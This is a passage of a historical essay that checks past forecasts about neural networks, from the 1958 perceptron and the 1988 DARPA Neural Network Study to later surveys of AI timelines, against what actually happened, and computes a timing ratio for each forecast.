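- GTE was installing a single-layer network in a light bulb factory, to stop the production line when something went wrong.
- Intel sold a word recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words.
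- Almost every long-distance telephone system contained an adaptive equaliser, which stabilised voice signals.

The equaliser was perhaps the greatest commercial success of all, and it consisted of one artificial neuron.

The demonstrations were more ambitious, but their results on Feynman's third question were mixed. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory had trained a network to distinguish ten vowels, and its error rate matched that of the best conventional program. Sejnowski's network, trained on 104 sonar echoes, distinguished a metal cylinder from a rock 90 percent of the time, which compared well with human operators and existing programs. Neural networks could therefore often match other methods on small problems, but the panels had to judge how they would perform on large ones.

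The panels declined to conclude that neural networks would save programmers a great deal of work. A network that has learned to recognise a cat can also learn to recognise a mouse, while a conventional program needs a new design, but the panels said frankly that too little was known about how training time would grow on real problems. They called for research on training and scaling. That was a good choice of question, and Bengio and LeCun were still writing about it twenty years later.

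### What the panels meant by size and speed

The panels measured everything in interconnects. An interconnect is a connection between two units, with a stored weight, so the number of interconnects a machine can hold limits the size of the network it can run. Sejnowski's sonar network had 60 inputs, up to 24 units in the middle and two outputs. The version with 12 middle units therefore had

60 × 12 + 12 × 2 = 744 interconnects

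Two layers of 4,096 units each, with every unit in one joined to every unit in the other, have about 16.8 million.

The DARPA Neural Network Study defined speed as the number of interconnects a machine could process per second. Each interconnect takes a multiplication and an addition, so a machine that performs two trillion arithmetic operations per second can process one trillion interconnects per second.

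On this scale, the panels estimated that the human brain has 10¹⁴ interconnects and processes 10¹⁶ per second, assuming that each connection works about 100 times a second. They put a fly's speed at 10⁹ per second. The computers that researchers were using for neural networks reached roughly 10⁷, a hundredth of the fly's speed. The most promising machine was the experimental MX-1/16, which combined 16 signal-processing chips. Its developers expected it to hold 50 million interconnects and process 120 million per second, compared with 50 million per second for a Cray supercomputer.

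MIT Lincoln Laboratory then forecast that new technology would reach about 10¹⁰ interconnects and 10¹² per second "over the next five or six years", which means by early 1994. Compared with the MX-1/16, size had to grow by a factor of 200 and speed by a factor of

10¹² ÷ (1.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 8,300 ≈ 2¹³

Thirteen doublings in six years is one every five and a half months. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, so ordinary progress would have given three doublings. The panels expected unusual hardware to supply the other ten.

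### The timing ratio under two criteria

The date the forecast came true differs greatly depending on whether the test is the first machine capable of the forecast size or speed, or the first network trained at that scale. The machine test is closer to the panels' wording, since they were writing about technology, but training such networks was what the technology was for. The ratios below all use six years, the more generous end of the forecast, counted from February 1988.

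For size, the machine came on time. A CM-5 supercomputer at Los Alamos had 32 gigabytes of memory by June 1993, enough for 10¹⁰ weights at two bytes each:

5.3 ÷ 6 = 0.9

For speed, it came late. At the start of 1994 the world's fastest supercomputer, in Japan, did about 124 billion operations per second on the standard test, or 62 billion interconnects, a sixteenth of the forecast. ASCI Red, a machine that the American government used to simulate nuclear weapons, passed two trillion operations in June 1999:

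11.3 ÷ 6 = 1.9

The date would be earlier if single-bit weights counted, because special chips could do cruder arithmetic much faster. If the machine had to be affordable for an ordinary laboratory, the date would be about ten years later, when graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars had the same peak speed.

Trained networks took far longer. AlexNet, in 2012, had 60 million weights, about 170 times fewer than the forecast. Its training speed was closer. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times in five or six days, and each picture needed roughly 2.1 billion multiplications, counting the backward pass:

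1.2 million × 90 × 2.1 billion ÷ 475,000 seconds ≈ 480 billion per second

That is about half of what the panels had expected by 1994. In June 2013, a group from Stanford and Nvidia reported training a network with about 11 billion weights on 64 graphics processors, which satisfied the forecast for both size and speed:

25.3 ÷ 6 = 4.2

Even the 2013 date favours the forecast, because that network learned features from unlabelled pictures and never came into general use. The first widely used networks with more than ten billion weights were language models, starting with one from Google in October 2019. Measured to that date, the ratio for size is 5.3.

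| | Forecast for early 1994 | First capable machine | Ratio | First trained network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10¹⁰ interconnects | June 1993 | 0.9 | June 2013 | 4.2 |
| Speed | 10¹² per second | June 1999 | 1.9 | 2012 or 2013 | About 4 |

The forecast was therefore either slightly early or more than four times too optimistic, depending on how it is read. In fairness, the panels promised machines, and their date for memory was excellent. But DARPA wanted to know when neural networks would be useful, and an official who read "five or six years" and planned for large working networks in 1994 would have waited until the 2010s.

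Networks much smaller than forecast were also able to disrupt other fields. A computer scientist interviewed for *Neurons spike back* (2018) recalled how a newcomer brought in "a big black box of deep learning with 100 million parameters", a hundredth of the forecast size, and disrupted everything.

### As complex as a bee

A February 1989 article, reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives*, reported that DARPA projected a neural network could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system within five years. That would be enough to detect stealth aircraft and monitor a battlefield. "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," said Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, because they can evade and can choose routes and targets.

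A honeybee has about a million neurons and roughly a billion synapses, the junctions between them. At the panels' rate of 100 operations a second for each synapse, a bee's brain would run at 10¹¹ interconnects per second. The synapse count and the speed are each a tenth of what the panels forecast, so the comparison to a bee was probably a cautious version of the same prediction. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Low-IQ Computing* (1989) took the comparison as a reason to expect little, telling readers that in five years networks "will only approach" a bee's complexity.

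The forecast is easy to score as a count of connections. Google researchers trained a network with about a billion connections in 2012, so it took 24 years instead of the predicted five, a ratio of 4.8. But Fields was talking about behaviour, and so is *Military Funding*, an undated web page that restates the prediction as a system "with the intelligence of a bee". A billion connections don't give a machine a bee's ability to find its way home, and Google's network did a different task, picking out cats and faces in still pictures from videos. There is no agreed test of bee-level intelligence, so that version of the forecast gets no ratio.

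Expectations for machines with human abilities were much more modest. In Garfinkel's *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain* (1988), researchers' estimates of when a machine would be able to think ranged from 20 to 50 years away, or never.

### The hardware that was supposed to do it

The panels expected combinations of digital signal-processing chips to come first. Charge-coupled devices, which do arithmetic by moving packets of electric charge across a chip, would be ready in about three years. Chips made of gallium arsenide, a faster material than silicon, would be usable within five years. Optical systems, which store weights as holograms and connect units with light, would arrive last and have the largest capacity. Analog chips were attractive because a single resistor could act as a weight. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by its conductance,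 and currents that meet in a wire add up.

The panels were wrong about the mechanism. In *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, Alspector and Dietterich (2020) describe how DARPA's money produced both analog and digital neural network chips, which "relentless progress in digital technology" then overtook. Joshua Alspector had designed such chips himself and sat on the study's hardware panel. While designers worked on a special chip, the ordinary processors it had to compete with kept improving. In the same article, Dan Hammerstrom, whose own company made one of the chips, puts the speed of a recent graphics processor at 10 trillion operations per second. That is five times what the panels forecast, and the processor uses silicon and digital arithmetic.

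The panels came closer to what happened when they described the hardware researchers needed. They wanted a cheap, easily programmed machine with many digital processors working in parallel, and they judged that supercomputers offered little more than systems costing far less. Graphics processors eventually met that description, but the panels didn't forecast them.

### What the panels got right

The DARPA Neural Network Study concluded that, if neural networks fulfilled their potential, people could use them for machine vision, speech recognition, signal processing and robotics without writing special software for each application. Deep learning later dominated vision and speech, and a single general method replaced a great deal of specialised software. The forecast gave no date, so it can be credited only for predicting the direction of progress.

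The panels sorted the applications they saw into vision, signal processing, classification, robotics, speech and sensor fusion (combining data from several instruments), but had no category for language. The nearest thing to work on text was Sejnowski's NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, and the panels filed it under speech.

The panels were also right that computers were holding the field back. They warned that without better ones, neural networks would "once again drift off into the wilderness", as they had after 1960. Computers did improve, but too slowly to keep the field in favour. Alspector and Dietterich say that earlier researchers did not succeed with deep networks largely because they lacked the computing power. They add that the field also declined because rivals such as the support vector machine had better theoretical foundations, a reason the panels had not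 foreseen.

Lupo and the panels disagreed in print about the importance of neural networks as a whole. Lupo wrote in the foreword that, in his personal view, they would provide "the next major advance in computing technology". *Military Funding* also attributes to him the remark that "The future of machine intelligence is not AI". By AI he meant the rule-based programs called AI in the 1980s, and if the remark is genuine, he was right. The panels thought it highly unlikely that neural networks would replace such programs, and expected the networks to "find a niche". Lupo, the official who paid for the study, was closer to the truth than the experts he consulted, although he gave no date and had staked his own office's reputation on the subject.

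### Whether more money would have saved the forecast

The panels forecast that neural network research would face no major hardware bottleneck in the period "if a balanced technology development program is pursued". A supporter can therefore argue that DARPA never funded the programme they had in mind, and that the forecast should be excluded rather than counted as a failure.

There is something to this. In July 1988 the study's authors suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, as Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, reported, or about $50 million a year. (*Military Funding* gives $390 million.) In November the Pentagon announced $33 million over 17 months and put off any decision about more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). At the recommended rate, 17 months would have cost about $71 million:

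33 ÷ 71 = 0.46

So DARPA began at a little under half the proposed level and wanted evidence before going further. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* called the programme a "seed grant" and listed its first aims as sonar, continuous speech and automatic target recognition. It said neural networks would be compared on speed, accuracy and cost with Bayesian classifiers, a standard statistical method.

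But funding continued after 17 months. Alspector and Dietterich write that early successes led to a full-scale programme and that the whole effort lasted the eight years the panels had asked for. Their article, a favourable account of DARPA's achievements, says the networks showed "clear superiority" in tests on speech, sonar and target recognition. The programme also paid for the specialised chips that the panels wanted, but these lost to ordinary processors, whose makers could spread their costs over millions of customers. Doubling DARPA's budget would hardly have changed that, and a twofold shortfall in funding is a poor explanation for a sixteenfold shortfall in speed.

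The reply is stronger against the ratios for trained networks. A fast enough machine existed from 1999, but nobody trained a network of the forecast size for another 14 years. With a large budget, neural network researchers might have bought time on such machines, but they would still have needed training data. Bill Gourgey, who introduced the reprint for Popular Science, identifies data, which the internet later supplied, as the missing ingredient in 1989. The panels asked for realistic databases, but they wanted them for measuring performance. The sonar network had learned from 104 examples, and the panels did not forecast how many a network with ten billion weights would need.

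## Other neural network forecasts from 1958 to 2001, and how many failed on timing

For thirty years before the DARPA study, enthusiasts told the public what neural networks would do, and people still cite their mistakes as a warning about AI in general. Choosing only the worst predictions would make any field look foolish, so a fair count needs a rule. This section counts a forecast, with or without a deadline, if a named person, company or government body made it in public on a known date and expected a neural network to do the job.

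The rule leaves out the seven pioneers, whose forecasts are already scored, and everyone who expected success from other kinds of AI. Forecasts from that second group could be just as bad. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and preferred logic to neural networks, told the Pentagon in the early 1960s that building a machine with human-level intelligence would take a decade, according to *When Is the Singularity?* (Markoff, 2016). His ratio would be about 6 even if today's systems counted as human-level.

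### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt (1958) described the perceptron in the magazine of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, where he worked. The simplest version has a grid of light sensors, wired at random to a middle layer of "association units". Half of these units favour one answer, which can be called 1, and half favour the other, 0. Each unit has a strength, and a picture activates some units in both halves. If V₁ and V₀ are the combined strengths of the active units in each half, the machine answers

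1 if V₁ > V₀, and 0 if V₁ < V₀

To teach it to tell squares from circles, the experimenter shows it squares while forcing the answer 1, then circles while forcing the answer 0. A unit grows stronger whenever it is active, and faster if it belongs to the half that matches the answer. A new square activates many of the same units as the earlier squares, so V₁ will usually be larger.

Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each half, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify 92 percent of shapes it had already seen and 85 percent of new ones. More units would bring both figures closer to 100 percent. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the theory's main predictions. He expected the same method to work for letters, human profiles and types of aircraft.

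### What Rosenblatt said and what the newspapers printed

On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented the perceptron to reporters at the Weather Bureau near Washington. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, compare the press coverage with what the reporters had seen. The machine had not been built yet, so they saw a simulation, probably running on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704. It learned to tell punched cards with a square on the left from cards with a square on the right, with 97 percent accuracy.

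The most famous claim from that day is that the perceptron would lead to machines able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious of their own existence. The *New York Times* attributed this prediction to the Navy, as The Conversation notes. The Times credited Rosenblatt with a narrower claim, that it would be possible "in principle" to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious. Popular Science later quoted him without "in principle", which makes a remark about what is possible sound like a promise, though neither version gave a date.

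The *Times* also printed a prediction, without attributing it to anyone, that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. At least part of it came from Rosenblatt, since his own article said that a machine for translating spoken language was one stage beyond what then seemed attainable. He also imagined perceptrons that would summarise scientific papers, land aircraft and describe other planets for astronomers.

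He then added cautions that hardly anyone repeats. He wrote that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future", and that the next stage might take two years or ten. The cost of an association unit would have to fall to a few percent of what it was.

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma newspaper's headline about a Frankenstein monster. But he deserved some of the blame. Dobson and Mosteirin say that a *Christian Science Monitor* reporter wrongly described the perceptron as able to perceive and identify things without human training, but Rosenblatt had made almost the same claim in the first paragraph of his own article.

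He based the claim on a theorem about the Class C′ perceptron, in which the units' strengths faded over time. According to the theorem, this small change would let the machine sort any surroundings into meaningful classes without a teacher. He had only begun to simulate this perceptron when he published the article.

The Navy was sometimes at least as careful as Rosenblatt. In December 1958 he told *The New Yorker* that Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at the Office of Naval Research, disliked loose talk about mechanical brains and preferred to call the perceptron a self-organising system. Rosenblatt added that a self-organising system is exactly what any brain is.

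### The machine due in a year

Rosenblatt set a clear deadline only for the hardware, writing that a working Class C′ perceptron was "scheduled for completion within the next year". According to Markoff, the *Times* reported that the Navy planned to build a "thinking machine" in about a year for about $100,000. Dobson and Mosteirin write that the Navy planned to spend that sum on the project in 1959, after $40,000 in 1958, so the newspaper may have mistaken a year's budget for the price of a machine.

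Rosenblatt's team did build it. The Mark I perceptron had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, and motors turned its adjustable resistors to change the weights. Its operators' manual is dated February 1960, 19 months after the press event:

19 ÷ 12 = 1.6

The schedule had already slipped once. In an internal proposal of April 1957, Rosenblatt allowed 18 months for a first machine, but it took about 34, or 1.9 times as long. This forecast is not counted here because the proposal was not public. Either delay is modest for a new kind of machine.

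By a stricter standard, Rosenblatt's forecast failed, because he never managed, by the means he had named, to make a machine that formed its own concepts. Dobson and Mosteirin describe his design as very much supervised, with an operator supplying the right answers. By 1962 Rosenblatt had concluded that simple perceptrons generalised poorly, and that they could not generalise at all if a new picture fell on none of the sensors that the training pictures had used. He now thought that a network would need another layer, or connections among its middle units, to group similar things spontaneously.

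Some later accounts leave out the delay. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* applies a *Times* headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", to the Mark I, which did not yet exist.

### What Rosenblatt expected by 1962

In his book, Rosenblatt said his existing perceptrons were most likely to succeed at reading printed characters, recognising words spoken one at a time, and recognising objects against simple backgrounds. He thought that competing with a person under everyday conditions would take a great deal more fundamental knowledge. He gave no dates, but he was right about which would come first, as neural networks read characters commercially long before they could handle ordinary photographs.

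He also came close to identifying what was missing. By then he trained perceptrons by correcting their mistakes. In modern notation, if *x* is the signal arriving on a connection, *t* the right answer (0 or 1) and *y* the machine's answer, the weight *w* changes to

*w* + η(*t* − *y*)*x*

where η is again the step size. A correct answer changes nothing. Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron trained by error correction would always learn the right classification, provided that some set of weights could produce it.

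Sometimes no such weights exist. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on if exactly one of them is 1. It switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold θ. The four cases require

0 ≤ θ, *w*₁ > θ, *w*₂ > θ, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition.

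A middle layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect "the first input without the second" and another can detect the reverse. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had a middle layer, and he knew that a suitable one could in principle handle any classification. But he usually wired the connections into it at random and left them fixed. He listed finding an efficient way to train those connections among the foremost unsolved problems, and one section of his book is about "back-propagating error correction". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised a practical method 24 years later. Rosenblatt deserves credit for knowing what the field needed, though he did not say when anyone would find it.

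Rosenblatt was less accurate about language. He thought a computer would probably have to share people's sensory experience before it could understand what words refer to, and that this was a necessary step towards a truly useful problem-solving machine. The first version of ChatGPT worked only with text, and millions of people found it useful. Even if it did not really understand the words, his forecast was also about usefulness.

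This got little follow-up in the next few years. Neural networks were "almost abandoned" in the second half of the 1960s, according to Olazaran's *History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993).

### The forecast that Widrow did not make

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in a trade magazine (Brooks 1988, *AI*) that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. If his account is right, the professor allowed one year for something that took about sixty.

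When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he identified the professor as Bernard Widrow, who later directed the DARPA study, and went back to what he thought was the original paper. Widrow had connected six artificial neurons, called Adalines, to an IBM computer. Each had 16 inputs and an adjustable threshold:

6 × 17 = 102 weights

After eight months, Widrow's group found that a quarter of the weights had not been adapting at all, mostly because of bad soldering and other manufacturing faults. The machine had learned to classify patterns anyway. The group planned to build a larger version with about 1,500 weights in the next year.

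The paper ended with a vision, for which Widrow set no date, of an "adaptive computer" that people would teach by example, in their own language, instead of programming it. Brooks had apparently combined this vision with the one-year plan for new hardware, and he now admitted to "overstating the things that I said he was overstating". He still thinks Widrow's hopes were wildly premature, and GPT-3's size supports him, at more than 100 million times as many weights as the planned machine. But he concedes that Widrow was right about the direction, because people now ask language models in English to write programs.

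The count therefore includes two forecasts by Widrow. His forecast of an adaptive computer had no deadline and was broadly right. He did set a deadline for the 1,500-weight machine, but Brooks does not report whether he met it, so that forecast has no ratio.

Popular Science made a different exaggeration in 1989, reporting that Adaline had been able to "translate speech" and forecast San Francisco's weather better than any weatherman. Such errors can make the optimism of the 1960s look more foolish or more justified than it was.

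### NETtalk and the neural network companies

NETtalk did more than any other demonstration to bring neural networks back to public attention in the 1980s. Sejnowski played a recording of its babble turning into recognisable words to a full lecture hall at Columbia University. The network, with about 300 units and more than 10,000 connections, learned to convert written letters into 55 speech sounds. For each letter, the program compared the network's sound with the right one and used backpropagation to reduce the error. Its first training text was 500 words of a first-grader's conversation. According to Popular Science, it later trained on 1,000 words and within a week had produced a 20,000-word pronouncing dictionary.

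In the remarks that Popular Science printed, Sejnowski described only what the network had done, especially its ability to pronounce words that were not in its training data, and made no predictions. The magazine itself listed self-navigating tanks, smart missiles, face recognition and computer bond traders among the promised uses of neural networks. The rule excludes this list because the magazine did not attribute it to anyone or give dates.

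By then more than 100 companies were working on neural networks. Robert Hecht-Nielsen's company in San Diego and Synaptics in San Jose sold circuit boards for running them on ordinary computers, and Nestor sold software. Carver Mead was designing chips modelled on the retina and the inner ear for Synaptics. None of these companies gave a deadline in the article. Mead's chips were a research commitment, and Synaptics later became known for the laptop touchpad.

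By 1989 the companies had a set of narrow products. Besides its loan-screening network, Nestor had others that checked signatures and read handwritten numbers on cheques. Cheque reading, which LeCun's system at Bell Labs also did, became one of the clear successes of the period, as did fraud detection. In 1992 Hecht-Nielsen's company introduced Falcon, a neural network system for detecting suspicious credit card payments, and banks adopted it widely. These products made money for years while most researchers were losing interest in neural networks. They were successes for the technology, but they count as correct forecasts only if somebody had predicted them.

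### What the Navy expected in 1995

The Office of Naval Research was still funding neural networks 37 years after Rosenblatt's press event. Joel Davis, one of its programme managers, edited the office's *Science to Applications* (1995), a journal issue on a decade of the work. He began by writing that in 1985 he had predicted that biologically motivated networks "were shortly to be developed". But the sentence he then quoted from 1985 said only that the field had reached the point where realistic models of learning and memory could be developed. He added "shortly" in 1995. The original statement had no deadline, and whether it came true depends on how realistic a model has to be.

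Davis acknowledged that neural networks had "not yet revolutionized" computing. Most commercial programs for reading printed text used them, but alongside other methods, and he suggested that such hybrids might be the best route in the near term. That was a good guess, because when neural networks transformed speech recognition around 2012, the leading systems still combined them with older statistical methods.

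The same issue contains a forecast with a short deadline. Mark Gluck of Rutgers University had developed a network that learned the normal vibrations of a helicopter gearbox and raised an alarm when they changed. The network confirmed a fault in a Marine Corps helicopter, and engineers who took the transmission apart found three possibly serious gear faults that the crew had missed. Rear Admiral Marc Pelaez, the Chief of Naval Research, said the Navy expected to install such systems on a helicopter by spring for a demonstration. The issue gives no outcome, so this forecast has no ratio either.

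Leon Cooper, a Nobel laureate in physics and co-founder of Nestor, made a more ambitious forecast with two of the company's engineers. They described the Ni1000, a chip Nestor had developed with Intel. An ordinary scanner could read about 30 handwritten characters a second, and the editors expected the new chip to read 5,000 to 10,000. Cooper and his colleagues wrote that neural networks were "entering a time of hardware plenty", in which researchers would care more about accuracy and ease of use than about keeping networks small.

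They were right about the direction, but it was too early to talk of plenty. The chip classified a pattern by measuring its distance from up to 1,024 stored examples, each a list of 256 numbers:

1,024 × 256 = 262,144 stored numbers

Storing AlexNet's 60 million weights would have taken about 230 of these chips. The design was also closer to the kernel machines that Bengio and LeCun later criticised than to a deep network. As with the chips that DARPA paid for, the plentiful hardware was mass-produced processors that companies had developed for other purposes.

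### A billion neurons by 2001

In the mid-1990s, Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher in Kyoto, announced a plan for "a billion neuron artificial brain by 2001" in the title of a paper. He wanted to breed small networks inside special hardware by generating many variants, keeping those that performed best and altering them again. Engineers would then join thousands of the resulting networks into a brain.

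He had allowed himself about six years. No such brain existed by the end of 2001, and nobody has built one by his method since. In 2009, about 14 years after his announcement, a team led by IBM simulated more than a billion neurons on a supercomputer. If only the number of neurons matters, the ratio of actual to predicted time would be 2.3. But the simulation was a study of brain tissue that did not use his method and could not do the work of an artificial brain.

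De Garis also chose the wrong training method. Evolution by trial and selection gives little guidance about which of a billion weights to change, while backpropagation calculates a correction for all of them at once. The large networks that eventually succeeded all used backpropagation.

### How well Brooks did as a doubter

Sceptics' forecasts count as well as optimists'. In March 1988, as the DARPA panels were finishing their work, Brooks noted that companies were forming around neural networks, although the networks had rarely achieved anything beyond a computer simulation. He accepted that neural networks would have wider uses as computers got faster, but said they "really can't be expected to solve the world's problems".

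Brooks's forecast was accurate for more than twenty years. The enthusiasm collapsed in the 1990s, and useful but limited products such as cheque readers survived. An investor in 1988 would have done better to listen to Brooks than to the DARPA panels.

He was less accurate about the long run. Brooks doubted that there was a single key to intelligence, and expected researchers to work out a large collection of simpler processes one by one. Today the same basic method, a large network trained by backpropagation, is used for vision, speech, translation and programming. He could argue that these systems still cannot do much of what people and animals can, and in 2025 he called generative AI one of two current "maelstroms of hype". But the method has achieved much more than a reader of his column would have expected.

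He also wrote in his column that expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, were "here to stay". A reader of the 2025 version objected that although businesses still use rules in their software, hardly anyone calls them expert systems or builds them to capture an expert's knowledge.

### The count

| Who and when | Forecast | Years allowed | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
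| Rosenblatt and the Navy, 1958 | A working perceptron machine | 1 | The Mark I, by February 1960, but it needed a teacher | Late: 1.6 on a loose reading; never on a strict one |
| The Navy, 1958 | Machines that walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and are conscious | None given | Machines do the first four | Direction partly right |
| Rosenblatt, 1962 | Reading characters, separate words and simple pictures | None given | Networks did all three | Direction right |
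| Widrow, 1962 | A machine with about 1,500 weights | 1 | No reported result | No ratio |
| Widrow, 1962 | Computers that people teach in their own language | None given | People instruct language models in English | Direction right |
| Davis, 1985 | Realistic models of learning and memory | None given | Depends on the standard of realism | Unclear |
| Brooks, 1988 | Modest successes, and no single key to intelligence | None given | Modest success for two decades, then one method spread | Right at first, doubtful later |
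| Cooper and colleagues, 1995 | Plentiful hardware for neural networks | None given | It came, from other kinds of chip | Direction right; mechanism wrong |
| Pelaez, 1995 | A fault detector installed on a helicopter | Less than 1 | No reported result | No ratio |
| De Garis, mid-1990s | An artificial brain with a billion neurons | About 6 | Nobody built it by his method | Never achieved by the means proposed |

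Only four of the ten forecasts had deadlines, and none of those four is known to have come true on time. One came true late, one never came true by the means proposed, and two have no reported result. The DARPA panels' forecast also meets the rule. Including it makes five forecasts with deadlines, three of which have known outcomes. All three failed on timing in at least one respect, although the DARPA panels were right about memory.

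Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The six forecasts without deadlines did better, with three right about the direction and two partly right. This is consistent with enthusiasts having a reasonable sense of what neural networks might do but little idea when. The scoring also explains part of the difference, because a forecast without a deadline can't be marked late.

The sample is also biased towards bold forecasts. Editors print and historians quote the claim that a machine will be conscious, but people soon forget a statement that practical applications are a long way off, even when the same person wrote both. Brooks's version of Widrow's forecast, printed 26 years after the paper, was far bolder than the original. A complete record would contain more forecasts that were cautious, and probably more that were accurate.

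It would also contain more routine company plans, some of which must have been completed on time. The makers of cheque readers and fraud detectors presumably told customers when their products would be ready, but histories of AI rarely include such promises.

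## What surveys and databases of AI predictions show about builders

Surveys partly correct for the bias towards bold forecasts, because every respondent gets the same question. Collections of published predictions still have this bias, but they cover more years and more kinds of people. Together, the two sources might show whether people who build AI have predicted it better than people who don't. Nearly all of this work is about one event, the arrival of human-level AI.

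### The 1972 survey

In June 1972 Donald Michie, who ran a department of machine intelligence in Edinburgh, organised a meeting of ten men at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of intelligent machines. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reports that Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He later sent the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. One question was when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult human.

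Muehlhauser, who studied old AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gives the results. Twenty-seven percent expected such machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The most optimistic group was wrong by 1992. Even if today's systems count as human-level, the timing ratio for a forecast of 20 years is

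54 ÷ 20 = 2.7

The 50 years ended in 2022, and few people would say that any system then matched an adult. So the most pessimistic group has been the most accurate, and nearly three-quarters of the respondents were right to expect a wait of more than 20 years. The median answer was 50 years. But *Michie and overoptimism*, by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, points out that respondents seem to have had only five options, so somebody who thought 35 years may well have rounded up.

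Public statements from the same period were much more hopeful. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, for a ratio of 4. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would overtake human scientists by 1978, which also gives a ratio of 4 if today's systems count, and more if they don't. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes six public predictions of human-level AI from before 1980, and all six allowed less than the 30 years that is the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would be

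(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6 percent

So the specialists as a group were more cautious than those who made headlines. But all 67 respondents were computer scientists, so their answers cannot show whether specialists predicted better than other people. The survey also does not give separate results for the few respondents who may have worked on neural networks, which were in disrepute by then.

### Doubters of the early 1960s

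Some of the best forecasts of the period came from people whose main work was not building thinking machines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. In 1963 he discussed the attempt to imitate the brain with networks of artificial neurons. He wrote that the largest simulated networks had a few thousand neurons, while the brain had about ten billion (the modern estimate is 86 billion). He called the work important and thought it had "a long-range future", but did not expect spectacular results within ten or twenty years unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

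Shannon was right about both direction and timing. His twenty-year forecast ran to 1983, three years before the backpropagation paper, and neural networks had produced nothing spectacular by then. Two years before making it, he had suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, in which components worked together in groups and no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run on ordinary digital chips.

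John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, heard both John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky argue for more optimism in 1961 and was not persuaded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the rule-based AI of the day in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges that his criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Outsiders were not always right, though. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof ruled out machine intelligence, and Muehlhauser found the argument so weak that he stopped reading after four chapters. Muehlhauser read all of these critics with half a century of hindsight.

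### How Armstrong and Sotala built their database

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to compare experts' predictions with everyone else's. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

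Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 into one year:

1. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
2. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.
3. If the source was a set of expert opinions, he took the median expert, so a survey of dozens of people could count as one prediction.
4. If the forecaster dated something a little below or above human level, he used that date unchanged.

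Some predictions needed a judgement call. "Within thirty years" could mean any time in the next thirty years, with a midpoint of 15 years, or about thirty years from then.

Armstrong and Sotala then measured how far ahead each prediction placed human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A forecaster who picks 20 years can claim that the work matters soon, with little risk of being proved wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

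Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to expect experts to predict AI badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has had that kind of feedback about human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes steady work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that takes a new idea, which they mostly can't. The pioneers' record fits this distinction quite well. For instance, Hinton correctly forecast networks with a trillion weights, and building them mainly required more of what engineers were already doing.

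### The mistake in the comparison

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was wrong, so their conclusion that the two could not be told apart is not a reason to distrust the builders.

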